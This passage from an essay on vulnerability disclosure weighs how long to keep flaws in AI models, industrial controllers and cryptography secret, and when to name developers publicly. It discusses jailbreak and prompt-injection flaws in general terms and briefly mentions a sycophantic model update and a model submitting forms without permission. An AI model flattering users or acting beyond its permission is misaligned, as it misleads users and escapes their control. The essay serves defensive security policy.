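| Hosted model: new filter | 5 days | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Hosted model: further training | 30 days | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |
| Open-weight model: corrected version released | 90 days | 1.4% | 5% | 49% |
| Controller: vendor ready to publish a remedy | 180 days | 3% | 10% | 74% |
| Controller: owner installs the patch | 2 years | 11% | 36% | Over 99% |

For a hosted model, waiting for the filter is clearly worthwhile, because the risk is small even at the highest rate and the filter protects every customer at once. The case for keeping the whole matter secret for 90 days is much weaker. About 30 days would usually give the developer time to add a filter, test it against variants of the attack and start further training. If the developer has done nothing by then, more time probably won't help.

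No finder can realistically keep a controller flaw secret until every owner has installed a patch. Even if others rediscover only 20% of flaws a year, they would find more than a third in that time. A 90-day window can still be useful if the vendor and a coordinator use it to prepare advice on isolating the controller. Owners can follow that advice within days or weeks, so the publication date should depend more on the advice than on the patch.

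A flaw in an open-weight model will never be fixed in every copy, because some people won't replace theirs. It is reasonable to wait for the corrected version before publishing, but waiting longer only delays the warning. Disclosure should also depend on whom the flaw endangers. If a stranger can use it to trick a company's AI assistant, the company can defend itself by adding its own filter or removing the assistant's access to sensitive files. If the flaw lets people get dangerous help from a model on their own computers, the owner of the copy may be the attacker, and publishing the method protects almost nobody.

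Stanley argues for making reports public immediately because a wider community can help with the repair. This argument fits the company's situation better than that of a person who wants to keep the flaw. Volunteers can write a filter for an open-weight model without waiting for its developer, but they can't make that person install it.

### Four levels of detail

A finder can publish the details of a flaw in stages. How much is safe to publish early depends on what those details would let users and attackers do.

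| What the finder publishes | What users can do | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Prepare, but not much else | Confirmation that there is something to find |
| Which products it affects | Check whether they use them and question the vendor | A place to search |
| Mitigations | Lower the risk before a repair | Often a clue to the faulty feature |
| A working method | Test their own systems and check the repair | An attack they can use immediately |

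In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing the first two levels early. It now publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. It keeps all technical details private until the usual time. Willis called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and said the policy is mainly meant for companies that build other vendors' components into their own products, so that they can prepare to pass on a repair.

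That is mostly right, but the notices do reveal some information. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed 44 open reports still within their deadlines, and 30 of them concerned Apple's image-handling software. Herr and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that anyone who follows what prominent researchers publish can guess which product is worth searching for flaws. Early notices could therefore make rediscovery more likely, although skilled attackers already knew that image software often has flaws.

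Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure on vendors but thought that a notice that doesn't indicate severity could easily cause unnecessary panic. He also noted that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Willis acknowledged that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, since only those vendors can fix the flaw. Most developers of hosted models are closer to that position, although companies that build applications on a hosted model could use an early notice to limit what the model may do.

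Withholding the working method protects users only until attackers reconstruct it. In the RAND data, skilled exploit developers took a median of 22 days to build an exploit for a flaw they already knew about, and they finished almost a third of the exploits within a week. Three weeks is enough for an AI developer that can add a filter in five days, but it makes little difference to a plant owner who needs two years. For a language model, the method may be a single sentence that even an unskilled attacker can paste into a chat window as soon as it is public. A finder can usually describe the effect of such a prompt and its failure rate without printing it.

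### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI combined these levels in an unusual way. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that weaknesses existed but did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies recommended moving to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers, which relies on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. They also brought forward their own deadline for switching, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

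The announcement came at the end of a confusing week, described in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On Monday Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new post-quantum standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA called for faster upgrades because of private reports from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said those reports did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

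Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames an "information vacuum" for the rumours, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The lack of detail probably made the alarm worse, but it was not the only cause, because people also had to distinguish between two separate discoveries and several official statements.

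The companies had good reason to withhold the methods. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so no vendor can release a quick patch, and organisations may need years to replace their cryptography. Even the name of an algorithm could help another laboratory with a powerful model decide where to search. The companies warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. If the chance of rediscovery were 20% a month, there would be a 79% chance that someone else had found a given weakness by the end of June 2027. Secrecy can therefore only give organisations more time to make the switch.

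The companies could have said more about severity, though. Johnson notes that neither they nor the government explained whether the discoveries weaken some assumptions or break a standard completely. Schneier's objection to Project Zero's notices applies even more strongly here, because almost everyone uses cryptography. The companies did help by saying which standards were unaffected. A rough minimum estimate of the resources an attack would require might have calmed people further without revealing how it works, if the companies could calculate one safely.

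Secrecy also makes a finding harder to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that when an attack works completely and runs in a few hours, its discoverers can share the code so that anyone can confirm it. A subtler improvement may need a computer-checked proof and experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right question. Anthropic allowed this kind of scrutiny in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher in detail, because neither affected a system in use. In December, readers had to trust the two companies and the government.

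### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

In a comment under Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Raphael Khoury suggested revisiting the work of the legal scholar Peter Swire in light of advances in AI. Swire's 2004 essay *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* tries to reconcile soldiers' belief that "loose lips sink ships" with many programmers' belief that secrecy provides no real security. Swire argues that each can be right, because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders, and which side it helps more varies.

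Publishing a warship's position gives the enemy valuable information and gives few friends a way to protect the ship. Attackers may learn little from the published code of a popular program that they couldn't learn by studying the program itself, while many defenders can use the code to find and repair faults. When the information would help both sides a great deal, Swire favours sharing it with selected defenders, as a confidential report to a vendor and a coordinator does.

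Swire also explains why secrecy fails sooner for software than for a physical defence. A hidden pit may catch the first attacker, but it stops working once others know where it is. Secrecy protects less when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another, and more when defenders can keep changing the defence.

A hosted model has features of both situations. Attackers can try thousands of prompts and share those that work, but the developer can watch the attempts and change its filters every day. Keeping a method secret is therefore useful for a few weeks, but not for years. With an open-weight model, attackers can experiment unseen on their own computers, and their copy changes only if they change it. Secrecy will probably fail sooner, but disclosure may do less good, because many of the people who could repair their copies won't.

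Swire's model compares benefits and harms, so it doesn't address whether people have a right to know. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) isolate that question in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* by imagining a medical implant with a flaw that nobody can repair, because the maker has gone out of business, and that no attacker will ever exploit. Telling patients respects their right to make an informed choice, but some may have a useful implant removed out of needless fear. Someone who judges only by consequences would probably stay silent, whereas someone who starts from patients' rights would tell them.

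In practice, someone who finds a flaw can't know that nobody will attack, which strengthens the case for telling people. But the example still shows that a warning can itself do harm, as when a cardiologist told St. Jude patients to unplug useful transmitters. A warning about a model flaw should therefore tell users what to keep doing as well as what to stop.

### Whether pressure produces repairs

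The best-known statistical evidence that publicity speeds up patches comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), a study by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang of flaws recorded by CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw became public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely as before to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor previously had a 1% chance of releasing the patch each day, the typical wait would fall from about ten weeks to about four.

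That is a large effect, but it concerns conventional software from a time when disclosure deadlines were less common. It is also an effect on how soon vendors released patches, and a hurried patch can be incomplete. The researchers did not assign flaws to publication at random, so some of the difference could reflect which flaws became public. The industrial equipment and robot cases are consistent with a smaller and less reliable effect. Publicity very probably hurried St. Jude, and it may have influenced Universal Robots and Unitree, but Project Basecamp did not get insecure controllers replaced quickly.

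A recent French study seems to show that private reports do not lead to more fixes. Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, examined the internet-facing systems of 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March 2026. They found problems such as exposed databases and servers with known flaws, and sent private reports about 43 of the organisations' domains. When they checked again in November, organisations that had received a report had fixed 23 of 44 serious problems (52%), and the others had fixed 19 of 35 (54%).

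These groups are too small to rule out a useful effect. A standard calculation gives a 95% range for the difference from about 24 percentage points worse with a report to about 20 points better. The groups also differed from the start, since the reported domains had a much higher number of serious problems each. Some organisations in the group without reports may have received one anyway. A trade newspaper also published a summary of the study in April, which could have prompted repairs in both groups.

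The French study also mostly tested notification rather than ordinary coordinated disclosure. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) defines disclosure as a finder telling a vendor about a new flaw, and notification as telling the operators of particular machines about a known one. The French notifications went out once by email, with no follow-up and no threat to name anyone. Notification can work better than this. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software that became public in 2014, operators who were warned patched faster than those in a comparison group.

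The French result is therefore fairly good evidence that a finder shouldn't rely on a single email, though it is weak evidence against private reports in general. A follow-up message, a coordinator and a fixed publication date each add some pressure without giving attackers any information.

### When to name an AI developer

Publicly naming a developer is most likely to help when the developer could reduce the risk quickly and has chosen not to. Even then, naming it isn't enough. The Bad Characters paper named several companies that could have filtered out the hidden characters, and almost nothing changed. Customers, journalists or regulators have to notice the problem and ask for something specific. A public list showing the date of each report and the developer's response would make that easier.

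Publicity is also fairly safe when a flaw harms users without any attacker. People who complained about the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not teach criminals a new way to attack. The same would apply to a public warning about a model that submits forms without permission, and customers could act on it immediately by limiting what the model may do.

Publicly naming the developer mainly helps attackers when the finder has to publish the attack method to be believed and the developer can't block that method. One example is a prompt that gets dangerous instructions from an open-weight model. Even under strong public pressure, the company could only improve its next version. The UniPwn disclosure had some of the same problem, because the finders released a working exploit when owners had no complete fix to install.

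Transferable flaws require more caution. If a finder publishes a prompt to shame one developer, attackers will try it on every other model, including those of companies that never received a report. The finder should first ask a coordinator to warn the other developers. The finder can still name the developer that refused to act, but without publishing the prompt. Naming only one company for a weakness that all of them share would also be misleading.

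Public pressure can't produce a fix that nobody knows how to make, such as a complete defense against prompt injection. Finders would do better to demand a mitigation whose effect outsiders can check, such as tighter limits on what the model may do.

For a hosted model, a reasonable sequence would be to report the flaw privately with a 30-day deadline, go to a coordinator if the developer doesn't answer within about a week, and name the developer at the deadline if it has taken no useful step. The finder could then publish the flaw's effect and any advice for users, but hold back the method until a filter is working or attackers are clearly using the method already. If an attack is under way, the warning should come much sooner.

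Readers also need a way to judge the accusation when the method is secret, especially if the finder gains from alarming people. The finder can give the full evidence to a coordinator or an independent tester and ask them to confirm publicly that the flaw is real. That would have spared St. Jude's patients much of their uncertainty in 2016 without anyone publishing an attack.
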